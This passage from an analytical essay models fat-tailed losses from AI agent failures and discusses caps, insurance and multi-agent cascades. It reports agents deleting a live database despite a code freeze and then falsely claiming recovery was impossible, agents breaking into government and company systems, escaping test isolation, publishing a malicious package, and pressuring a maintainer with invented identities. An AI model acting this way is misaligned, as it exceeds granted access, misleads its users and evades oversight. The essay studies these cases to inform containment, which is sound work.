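where $E$ stands for the average. $E[Y^{\alpha}]$ doesn't depend on $x$, so as long as it isn't zero, $X$ has the same tail exponent as $V$. Breiman's lemma, named after the statistician Leo Breiman, extends this to every fat-tailed $V$, as an approximation for large $x$. It even allows $Y$ to exceed 1, as it would if a firm's customers lost more than the firm did, provided that the average of $Y^{\alpha+\varepsilon}$ is finite for some small positive $\varepsilon$.

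With Axtell's exponent of 1, $E[Y^{\alpha}]$ is the average share lost. Suppose 99 failures in 100 do no lasting damage and the other one destroys a tenth of what the agent can reach. The average share lost is then 0.001, so the chance that a failure costs more than 10 million dollars is one thousandth of the chance that the agent had more than 10 million dollars within reach. Better models or backups might halve the average share, which would make every large loss half as likely. But a loss of more than 100 million dollars would still be a tenth as likely as a loss of more than 10 million.

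All of this holds only if an agent's access scales with the size of its firm. If the value an agent can reach grows as firm size to the power $\gamma$, the tail exponent becomes $\alpha/\gamma$. The table shows three cases for $\alpha = 1$, with reach measured in multiples of an agent's reach at the smallest firm.

| How reach grows with firm size | Tail exponent of reach | Reach at a firm 10,000 times the smallest | Chance that reach exceeds 1,000 |
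|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 1 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| As the square root | 2 | 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| Not at all | none (bounded) | 1 | zero |

Axtell measured firm sizes, not the access of firms' agents, so his result doesn't show which row is closest to reality. A large company may run more agents instead of giving each one more access. Ten thousand agents that can each open one customer's file raise $N$ without changing $X$, whereas a single agent with administrator access to all the files raises $X$. Large firms may also keep better backups. $Y$ would then shrink as $V$ grows, which thins the tail much as slower growth in access does. The inheritance argument is mathematically sound, but whether it applies depends on how companies grant access to their agents.

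### Two destroyed databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite instructions to change nothing. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* gives the agent's own count of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

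The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. $D$ was 1 for the database, but $U$ turned out to be small because Lemkin did not accept the agent's answer. If he had, an ordinary chatbot error would have made the loss permanent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, which reduces $V$, and improve its rollback system, which reduces $U$.

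PocketOS also recovered its data. In both cases the agent deleted an entire live database, which caused a bad few days but could have ended the business if the data had not been recovered.

Recovery was harder in an attack that the security company Sysdig reported in July 2026. *Security briefing* (Morin, 2026), Sysdig's own summary, describes an AI agent that ran a complete ransomware operation, encrypting a victim's data and demanding money for the key. Unlike the Replit deletion, the attack was deliberate, but the agent's errors made the outcome worse for the victim. The agent never stored the encryption key, so paying could not have restored the production database. It may also have hallucinated the payment address, which matched a well-known example from technical documentation. The ransom note suggested that the attacker had copied the data, but Sysdig found no sign of a copy.

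A victim of ordinary ransomware can often choose between paying and rebuilding, so the ransom sets a rough limit on the loss. Here the errors removed that choice. Artzt and deVadoss note in *Agentic AI and the law* that cyber insurance usually pays the ransom, which would not help in this case, so the victim must rely on whatever cover it has for destroyed data and interrupted business. Sysdig did not name the victim, and none of these accounts gives a figure for the damage.

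People supplied a good part of $V$ in this attack. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* reports that a person chose the victim and set up the servers behind the attack. The agent also used a powerful database login that had not come from the systems it searched, which suggests that someone had obtained it in an earlier break-in. Michael Clark of Sysdig told CyberScoop that paying to run an agent can now replace the skill such an operation used to require. If he is right, attacks of this kind will become more common, but not necessarily larger.

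How much a victim can restore also depends on what the attacker destroys. Morin describes later ransomware from the same operator that targets AI systems' files, including trained models. Many organisations don't back up their models as they do ordinary business files, and she estimates that rebuilding one costs $75,000 to $500,000.

### Copied data and reach that nobody granted

Backups can restore deleted data, but they can't undo a disclosure. Once somebody has copied a secret, $U$ is close to 1, and the loss depends on how sensitive the material was and how much of it leaked.

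In June 2026 an agent inside OpenAI was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one government agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that the agent copied internal files and non-public health statistics, and that the data were aggregated and contained no personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, that the agent had read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or credentials, or deleted anything.

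The damage was small because of what the portal contained. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists earlier data breaches in Australia. One at the insurer Medibank compromised the data of about 9.7 million people. Another, at the prescription service MediSecure, exposed the health and personal information of about 12.9 million and forced the company into administration. If an agent had taken the same unauthorised step in a system like MediSecure's, the damage could have been on that scale.

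An agent might not get into such a system, though. Infobae describes the Medicare portal as old, and organisations have good reason to guard patient records more closely than statistics. If more valuable systems are harder to enter, the value of the systems that stray agents reach will have a thinner tail than the value of all systems. But stronger protection sometimes fails, as it did at MediSecure.

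An agent can also damage or copy more the longer it goes unnoticed. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion on 11 August, almost eight weeks after it happened, and did not notify Services Australia until 10 September. By then, according to Infobae, OpenAI's agents had accessed Australian government sites in at least four cases, including this one.

After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the runs, about one in 23,500, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had been asked to break into fictional computers and told that they had no internet connection, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the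 firm that supplied the tests had left them connected.

Four of the six runs affected the same company. The model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic considers the most serious impact it found. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company the model had not targeted, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the sixth run, an experimental model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

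Nobody had granted the models this access. An analyst who calculated $V$ from Anthropic's intended targets would have got zero, because those targets were fictional. $V$ also grew during the incidents, because stolen credentials opened further systems. The losses from a stray agent depend on the size of the organisation it happens to break into. This gives losses a second way to inherit the tail of firm sizes, one that could operate even if no firm gave its agents access in proportion to its size. It requires large organisations to be about as easy to break into as small ones, but Anthropic reports that its models succeeded with basic techniques, which work best on poorly defended systems.

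Unauthorised actions were far more common in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one security challenge by seven models in July 2026. In 10 of these runs, or about one in 12, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and 43 of the 122 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that the agent could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope. Like Anthropic, AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. Neither one in 23,500 nor one in 12 is therefore a good estimate for agents in everyday use.

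In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. $D$ was practically zero in the malicious-code case, so we can't learn anything about $V$ from the absence of harm. $V$ could have included the computers of everyone who later installed the software.

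### How much comfort to take from small losses

Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, published on 27 August 2026, says that the recent incidents involving agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta "did not cause reported damage". Agents got into live systems at several organisations, so the apparent absence of reported losses is evidence for the view that harm stays small.

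The wording is Reuters' own, though, and does not come from a study of insurance claims. It also predates the news of the Medicare breach by four weeks. Victims can't report intrusions they haven't noticed, and the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not detected theirs. Reuters adds that insurers have relatively little data on claims for losses caused by AI. An agent can also do damage using access a company deliberately gave it, and such a loss may not count as a security event under a cyber policy. It won't appear in claims under many general-liability policies either. Artzt and deVadoss report that since January 2026 the standard American form has allowed insurers to exclude generative AI, and that most large insurers have adopted this wording or something broader.

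QBE, one insurer in the Reuters article, sees AI as amplifying existing cyber risk rather than creating a new kind of risk. Even if agents only add to the existing risk, that risk already looks fat-tailed on the estimates that Chen and Wang collected.

A fat-tailed distribution would also usually produce only small losses over a short run of failures. In the earlier example, with an exponent of 1 and an average share lost of 0.001, suppose that every agent can reach at least 100,000 dollars. The chance that one failure costs more than a million dollars is then 1 in 10,000. Someone who studied 50 independent failures would have a 99.5 percent chance of seeing no loss that large, even though the mean loss would be infinite without a ceiling.

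The better argument for optimism rests on why the losses were small. If organisations systematically make their most valuable data hard to reach and keep copies of it, the share lost will fall as the stakes rise, and the tail will be thinner than the inheritance argument implies. The aggregated Medicare statistics fit this pattern fairly well, but the PocketOS recovery fits it less well because it depended on copies that happened to exist elsewhere.

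## Permission limits, backups and containment as caps on damage

A company that installs an agent can limit in advance how much damage a mistake can do. It can issue a key that opens only a test database, set a limit on the agent's payment card, keep backups that the agent's key can't open, and run a separate program that shuts the agent down after an hour. These caps work even if the agent is wrong about everything, and the company doesn't have to predict which mistake the agent will make. In the formula for severity, they reduce the value within reach ($V$), the share damaged ($D$) or the share of the damage that nobody can restore ($U$).

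### The normal-technology view

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the main statement of this position. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and see it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

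Many ways to control AI systems already exist. In computer security, the principle of least privilege gives a program only the access its task requires. Safety engineers build fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers, which stop it when a measurement crosses a threshold. Software designers can make actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to use such methods mainly because of market forces, since poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business.

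They also expect organisations to be slow to hand dangerous work to AI. In earlier research they listed about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple, decades-old techniques, and safety was a major reason. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand real-world driving only by a limited amount in each round. On this view, an agent that takes its instructions too literally will fail at some low-stakes task long before anyone trusts it with a high-stakes one.

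If an agent goes wrong or somebody misuses it, defences around the potential victim can still stop the damage. A model can't detect whether a persuasive email it writes is meant for marketing or fraud, but spam filters and browser warnings work the same way whoever wrote the message.

One of the paper's own examples shows a weakness in the argument about slow adoption, because hospitals are cautious institutions and a flawed tool still reached their patients. Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Epic had developed it using data that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which showed that the doctor already suspected it.

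Narayanan and Kapoor also name exceptions. A deployer might be so large that its failure would cause others to fail too, for example if one company's agent controlled almost every consumer device and deleted data everywhere. They exclude military AI from the analysis. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) added that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves.

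### How each cap changes the distribution

A spending limit caps the loss at a fixed sum only if it applies to the whole incident, and it doesn't make smaller losses any rarer. If an agent can spend up to 500 dollars per purchase and makes 200 purchases an hour, it can spend 1 million dollars in ten hours. A rate limit of ten purchases an hour would reduce that to 50,000 dollars.

Backups usually reduce all losses by the same proportion, which leaves the tail exponent unchanged. If they restore 95 percent of any damage, large losses become about 27 times rarer under the Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1. The same backups help far more when the tail is thin. If losses are exponential, the chance of exceeding the old mean falls from 37 percent to about 2 in a billion.

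Alarms and shutdown switches limit how long an incident lasts. If damage accumulates steadily, halving the duration halves the loss. But damage can also feed on itself, for instance when stolen credentials open further systems. Suppose the loss starts at $x_0$ and grows exponentially at a rate $g$, and that the chance of somebody stopping it is the same at every moment, at a rate $\lambda$. The duration $T$ then has an exponential distribution, and

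$$P(X > x) = P\left(T > \frac{\ln(x/x_0)}{g}\right) = \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\lambda/g}.$$

The duration is thin-tailed, but the loss follows a Pareto distribution with exponent $\lambda/g$. Responding twice as fast doubles the exponent, which makes the tail thinner, while proportional backups leave the exponent unchanged. The table shows this for a loss that starts at 1,000 dollars and doubles every day.

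| Average time until someone stops it | Tail exponent | Chance that the loss exceeds 1 million dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Half a day | 2.89 | 1 in 450 million |
| 1 day | 1.44 | 1 in 21,000 |
| 2 days | 0.72 | 1 in 146 |

At an average of two days, the mean loss is infinite unless something else ends the growth. An automatic shutdown after exactly three days would cap the loss at 8,000 dollars. Real incidents probably get easier to notice as they grow, which would thin the tail further.

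Slow adoption affects $V$, the value an agent could reach. Suppose that $V$ follows a power law with an exponent of 1 across firms, and that a firm with ten times as much at stake is half as likely to install an agent. Among the agents actually in use, the exponent is then about 1.3, and the chance that an agent can reach more than 1,000 times the minimum value falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 8,000. This protection lasts only while firms with more at stake are less likely to adopt. If they caught up quickly, the exponent would return to 1, even if no agent had become less reliable. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes it a normal technology.

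### When a cap fails

All of these calculations assume that the cap holds. Suppose instead that it nearly always does. An agent's incidents cost 50 dollars on average under a cap of 10,000 dollars, but once in a million incidents the cap fails and the average loss is 100 million dollars. The mean loss per incident is

$$0.999999 \times 50 + 0.000001 \times 100{,}000{,}000 \approx 150 \text{ dollars}.$$

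Cap failures account for 100 of those 150 dollars. Halving ordinary losses would save 25 dollars per incident, while halving the chance that the cap fails would save 50. Lowering the cap from 10,000 dollars to 1,000 would save at most the 50 dollars that come from ordinary losses.

This is a mixture of two distributions. If the cap fails with probability $p$, then

$$S(x) = (1-p)\,S_{\text{holds}}(x) + p\,S_{\text{fails}}(x).$$

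Above 10,000 dollars the first term is zero and only $p\,S_{\text{fails}}(x)$ remains. If losses without the cap are fat-tailed, losses with it are fat-tailed too, with the same exponent. So a hard cap that sometimes fails makes large losses proportionally rarer, much as a backup does, but doesn't bound their severity.

The company would probably not learn this from its own records. After 100,000 incidents, there is a 90 percent chance that the cap has never failed, in which case the average recorded loss is about 50 dollars. To be 95 percent confident that the cap fails less than once in a million incidents, the company would need about 3 million incidents without a failure.

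Engineers normally reach such small probabilities by combining caps. If a permission limit and a backup each fail independently in one incident in 1,000, both fail in one incident in a million. Suppose one incident in 10,000 also has a cause that disables both at once. Both caps then fail together about a hundred times as often, and the mean loss rises from 150 dollars to about 10,150, though neither cap looks noticeably worse when tested alone. The PocketOS deletion had such a shared cause, because one key let the agent delete both the live database and its volume-level backups.

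A cap fails together with the agent most directly when it is part of the agent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, mention a case in which OpenAI's agent Operator bought something for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for consent before irreversible actions such as purchases. In the Replit case, the code freeze was an instruction to the agent. Instructions and training can make failures rarer, but they don't limit the damage once the agent has ignored them, whereas a payment card that declines the purchase still would. Replit replaced an instruction with this kind of external cap when it decided to separate test databases from live ones.

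### Caps under test in 2026

Hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, the agents were trying to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that OpenAI had told the agents to attempt advanced attacks, and that a weakness in the test environment gave them access to the internet. Security experts quoted in the article think the agents might not have got out otherwise.

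Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry's claims, points out in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that the filters that normally block such behaviour were off, so the test was closer to an upper bound than to ordinary use. He still expects more incidents of this type, because every guardrail built so far has been permeable.

Switching off the filters can be reasonable if the test machines are isolated and stay isolated. In Anthropic's tests the isolation was missing from the start because of the misunderstanding with its supplier. OpenAI had asked its agents to look for security flaws, and the isolation around its tests had one. A barrier that withstands random mistakes for years may not last long against a system that keeps trying different ways around it. The $p$ in the mixture is the chance that the cap fails given what the agent is doing. For a capable agent with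 a reason to get out, $p$ could be far higher than the rate at which the barrier fails by accident.

The limit on duration also worked badly. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, pieced together a timeline from public reports. In it, the escape attempts started on 9 July and the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI discovered what had happened only between 18 and 20 July. Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents had already detected the break-in by then, which is a point in favour of defences on the victim's side. Two members of Congress then introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, though these controls can shorten an incident only after someone has detected it.

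The argument from slow adoption also doesn't apply to these incidents. Hugging Face and Services Australia did not install the agents that entered their systems, so caution about installing agents would not have protected them. Narayanan and Kapoor concede a similar point about deliberate attacks in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), where they say that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, whose *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) asked whether AI really is normal. For protection against such attacks, they prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, to restrictions on which models companies may release.

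Their precedent is the early internet. Worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers brought down leading shopping sites, until better software, faster patching and rewards for reporting flaws improved the defences. John Thickstun of Cornell University similarly argues in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’* that a model that can find weaknesses can help to repair them, if defenders have comparable technology. But repairs have to go through the slow organisations that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. They list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended, and they say that governments have so far done little about it. If attackers take up new models in weeks and hospitals take years, slow adoption makes extreme damage more likely for a while.

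### Deviation, bounded and strict loss of control

None of the 2026 incidents has led to a reported loss on the scale of a national disaster. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to separate such incidents from the cases that worry governments. They found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, only 12 of them concrete enough to put a cost on, and proposed three categories.

| Category | What it covers | Approximate cost | Concrete scenarios |
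|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, easy to contain | Below $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, hard but possible to contain | From $1.4 billion up to an existential catastrophe | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm to all of humanity, such as extinction | About $550 trillion | 4 |

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted this figure for inflation. They class the Replit deletion and the Operator purchase as deviations. On cost alone, the 2026 intrusions would also be deviations, although Kapoor and Narayanan call them loss-of-control incidents. The disagreement arises partly because Stix and colleagues meant persistence, the difficulty of stopping an incident, to be separate from severity but estimated both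 with the same dollar figure. An intrusion that its developer overlooks for a week therefore counts as easy to contain if it does little financial damage.

"Bounded" here means that people can eventually contain the event, even if nobody knows the largest possible loss. The category ranges from a bad cyberattack to a global catastrophe.

The boundaries also don't correspond to any break in a fat-tailed distribution. If losses followed a power law with an exponent of 1, about 1 in 1,400 of the incidents that cost more than 1 million dollars would also cost more than 1.4 billion, and with an exponent of 0.65, about 1 in 110 would. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios costs 30 billion dollars, so the literature that Stix and colleagues reviewed covers little of the range between a deleted database and a catastrophe, where a fat tail would first become visible. They do warn that some deviations may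 be early signs of something worse.

### Who gains from wider permissions, and who pays

Stix and colleagues recommend giving each agent only the permissions and tools it needs, but they expect economic and strategic pressure to grant more. An agent that can deploy its own code saves more labour than one that has to hand the code to a person. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is "an ever-present temptation" to let AI do larger tasks from end to end, but they think the resulting risks will act as a natural check. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and leads the market, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

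Four companies (the other is Tesla) are a small sample, and a car crash is an unusually visible failure. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast transport with social media, where harm is hard to trace to a product and market forces did not do enough. An agent that deletes its owner's database is like a car that crashes, but one that quietly copies a stranger's files is closer to social media, because the victim may never learn whose agent it was.

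Even a firm that courts always hold responsible can't pay more than it owns. Suppose the agent whose cap fails once in a million incidents causes 100 million dollars of harm each time it fails. These failures cost society an average of 100 dollars per incident, but a firm with 5 million dollars in assets bears only 5 dollars of that because it goes bankrupt. The firm would therefore lose money by buying a perfectly reliable cap for 20 dollars per incident, even though the cap would save society far more than it cost.

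Liability also depends on whom investigators blame. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating the Hugging Face incident. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that an investigation focused on the behaviour of "rogue" agents could make the company's defence for it, and that design and management decisions matter more. If the agent gets the blame, companies have less reason to pay for good caps on damage, which are theirs to choose.

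Insurance could correct some of this. An insurer that covered the full 100 million dollars would expect to pay an average of 100 dollars per incident, and could offer a lower premium to a firm with a better cap. According to *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published by the OECD, cyber insurers already have applicants fill in long questionnaires about their safeguards, and charge less when the safeguards are good. PYMNTS, a business news site, expects insurance for AI agents to depend increasingly on permission controls and monitoring.

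For now, many insurers are excluding the risk. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, and that regulators approved more than 80 percent of such requests. W.R. Berkley proposed excluding claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, while AIG asked for an exclusion but said it had no plans to apply it yet. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re finds that many companies using AI already lack cover for financial losses or data disclosures that the AI causes.

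Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, warns that insurers' exclusions could slow the adoption of a useful technology. If slow adoption keeps harm small, as some argue, the exclusions would help limit damage. They would slow large firms most, because those firms have the most to lose from an uninsured claim. If large firms' agents also have the widest access, exclusions could make extreme losses less likely. But exclusions put much less pressure on a small firm that has little to lose, even if it runs an agent capable of breaking into a large firm's systems.

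## Cascades: how one failure sets off others

A permission limit or a backup protects against what one agent does by itself. But companies increasingly let agents pass work to one another, and an agent that receives a wrong result can act on it while staying within its own permissions. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a company where one agent processes new employees, another gives them access to computer systems and a third sets up their pay. If the first agent creates a record for someone the company never hired, the others may open an account for that person and start paying a salary.

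A cascade is an incident in which one failure causes others. The loss can grow as it passes from stage to stage, which tends to produce a lognormal distribution. The number of failures can also grow, if one failure causes several others and each of those causes more, which can produce a power law.

### Chains that multiply the loss

Suppose an error passes through $n$ agents in a row, and agent $i$ multiplies the loss by a factor $M_i$. A factor above 1 means that the agent made things worse, perhaps by placing a larger order because of a wrong forecast. A factor below 1 means that it corrected part of the error. If the loss starts at $x_0$, then

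$$X = x_0 M_1 M_2 \cdots M_n, \qquad \ln X = \ln x_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln M_i.$$

The logarithm of the loss is a sum of random terms. If these terms are independent and have finite variance, the central limit theorem implies that their sum approaches a bell curve as the chain gets longer, so the loss approaches a lognormal distribution.

Suppose a loss of 1 dollar passes through ten stages, each of which triples it or cuts it to a third with equal chance. The median loss is still 1 dollar, because five triplings and five cuts cancel out. The average factor per stage is $(3 + 1/3)/2 = 5/3$, so the mean loss is $(5/3)^{10}$, or about 165 dollars. The maximum loss, $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ dollars, occurs in only one chain in 1,024 but accounts for about a third of the mean. Chains with nine triplings account for another 39 percent. Together, roughly 1 chain in 93 produces nearly three quarters of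 the expected loss, while 62 percent of chains end with a loss of 1 dollar or less.

Doubling the chain from ten stages to twenty leaves the median at 1 dollar but raises the mean to about 27,000 dollars and the maximum to about 3.5 billion dollars. An engineer who looked only at typical results would miss the increase.

The lognormal fits the middle of this distribution better than its upper tail. A lognormal whose logarithm has the same mean and variance as in the ten-stage example has a mean of about 418 dollars instead of 165, because it has no maximum.

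A chain of random length can have an even fatter tail. Suppose that after each stage the chain continues with probability $p$ and otherwise stops. The chance of a large loss then falls roughly as a power of its size, and the tail exponent $\alpha$ is the positive solution of

$$p \times E[M^{\alpha}] = 1.$$

For factors of 3 and 1/3, $\alpha$ is about 1.2 when $p$ is 0.5 and exactly 1 when $p$ is 0.6, which makes the mean infinite. A chain with a 60 percent chance of continuing has only 2.5 stages on average, so the mean can be infinite even when the average chain is short, as long as chain length has no fixed limit.

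Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested whether real agents pass on errors in a similar way. They inserted errors into six kinds of workflow built on three Qwen models and measured how strongly each agent's output changed when its input changed. They then combined these responses along the workflow to predict how much the final output would change. Across experimental conditions, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured changes, compared with 0.47 for a regression that skipped the intermediate steps.

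This supports the idea that one can work out the effect of an error stage by stage. But Yu and colleagues scored changes in text on a scale from 0 to 1, so no measured error could grow beyond 1. Financial losses have no such limit. If an agent changes one digit in a report, the change might score close to 0, but the next agent might use that digit to pay an invoice and overpay by a large amount.

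Text that is rewritten repeatedly can also lose accuracy steadily without any extreme outcome. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-3.5 rewrote 100 news articles over and over in different styles. Researchers tested how many factual questions it could still answer from each version. Correct answers fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6 percent of the remaining correct answers each time. An article can't lose more facts than it contains, and current models would probably lose fewer than GPT-3.5 did.

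Experiments of this kind mostly report averages, and rare cascades may not appear in them at all. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) used 250 runs with two agents and 250 with three, plus some with chains of five and seven. An outcome with a 1 in 1,024 chance, such as the worst path in the ten-stage example, would not occur in 78 percent of 250-run experiments.

### Failures that cause more failures

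The branching ratio $R$ is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. The original failure causes $R$ others on average, those cause $R^2$, and so on. If $R$ is below 1, the mean number of failures in a cascade is

$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}.$$

The full distribution depends on how the number of further failures varies. A simple assumption is that it follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, and that each failure spreads independently of the others. The chance that a cascade contains exactly $n$ failures is then

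$$P(n) = \frac{e^{-Rn}(Rn)^{n-1}}{n!} \approx \frac{1}{R\sqrt{2\pi}}\, n^{-3/2}\, e^{-n/n_c}, \qquad n_c = \frac{1}{R - 1 - \ln R}.$$

For sizes well below the cutoff $n_c$, the probability of a cascade of size $n$ follows a power law with exponent 3/2. Beyond the cutoff, it falls exponentially. At $R = 1$ the cutoff is infinite, so the power law has no upper limit. The probability of a cascade larger than $n$ then falls as $n^{-1/2}$, so the tail exponent $\alpha$ is 1/2 and the mean is infinite. This tail is fatter than any in the estimates Chen and Wang collected.

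| Branching ratio $R$ | Mean size | Median size | Cascades that end with the first failure | Cutoff scale | Chance of more than 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 61% | about 5 | practically zero |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 41% | about 190 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 | 37% | about 20,000 | 1 in 60 |

When $R$ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, cascades of more than 1,000 failures become about 1,700 times as likely, but the median cascade still has two failures and the share that end immediately hardly changes. A small increase in connection can therefore make very large cascades much more likely with little effect on the typical one. All three distributions in the table are technically thin-tailed, since each eventually falls exponentially, but at $R = 0.99$ the exponential fall makes cascades much rarer only once they reach tens of thousands of failures.

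When $R$ is above 1, a cascade may continue until it runs out of agents or somebody stops it. Most cascades can still die out by themselves, as about 82 percent do at $R = 1.1$.

The branching ratio depends on how a company connects its agents as well as on the agents themselves. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes the spread of an error among agents with the approximation

$$\mathbf{s}(t+1) \approx \big((1-\delta)I + \beta A\big)\,\mathbf{s}(t),$$

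where $\mathbf{s}(t)$ lists how likely each agent is to hold the error at step $t$, $I$ is the identity matrix and $A$ records which agents receive messages from which others. $\beta$ measures how readily an agent adopts an error from another agent, and $\delta$ how readily it drops the error again. The error spreads if $\beta$ times the largest eigenvalue of $A$ is greater than $\delta$, so the ratio of these two quantities plays the role of $R$.

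Suppose $\beta$ is 0.02 and $\delta$ is 0.3. In a ring, where each agent takes input from two neighbours, the largest eigenvalue is 2 and $R$ is about 0.13, however many agents there are. If every agent takes input from every other, the largest eigenvalue is the number of agents minus one, so $R$ is 0.6 for ten agents and about 1.27 for twenty. Errors therefore die out among ten agents but spread among twenty, even though no single agent has become less reliable. Reid and colleagues make the general point that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent in it is safe.

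In the *From Spark to Fire* experiments, errors quickly reached most agents in networks that were highly connected or had a central hub, and accumulated more slowly in decentralised networks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also cites simulations in which malicious prompts copied themselves from agent to agent.

*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) comes closest to measuring the distribution of cascade sizes. Venkatesh and Cui had groups of 8 to 512 agents work on reasoning, coding and planning tasks, and recorded over 1.5 million interactions. For each claim an agent made, they counted the steps that followed from it, such as delegated subtasks, revisions and contradictions. A power law with a cutoff fitted the cascade sizes better than a lognormal or an exponential did, and the largest cascades grew with the number of agents.

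The exponents for the probability of each size were between 2 and 3, so the tail exponent $\alpha$ was between 1 and 2. Without the cutoff, the mean would be finite and the variance infinite. The tail is fat up to the cutoff, though thinner than that of a branching process at $R = 1$. Venkatesh and Cui connect the cutoff with limits on how much text agents can process and exchange.

Most of the work in these cascades does no harm, and a large cascade may mean that agents divided a hard problem sensibly. Still, the result shows that activity can spread among agents in the way that fat-tailed harm would require. Whether errors spread the same way depends on how often agents correct them, which the study did not measure.

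### Crossing a threshold

A small change in conditions that pushes $R$ past 1 makes very large cascades possible. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, studies sudden changes like this in a more abstract model, without data. In the model, some property $a$ of an AI system, such as its computing power, its degree of agency or the intensity of attacks on it, fluctuates at random. The loss is zero while $a$ is below a critical value $a_c$, but above it the system jumps to a new state in which the loss can be enormous.

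Whether this produces a fat tail depends on what happens just past the threshold. Let $u = a - a_c$ be the overshoot, and suppose that the loss $Y$ grows as $u^k$ for some positive $k$. Then

$$P(Y > y) = P(u > y^{1/k}).$$

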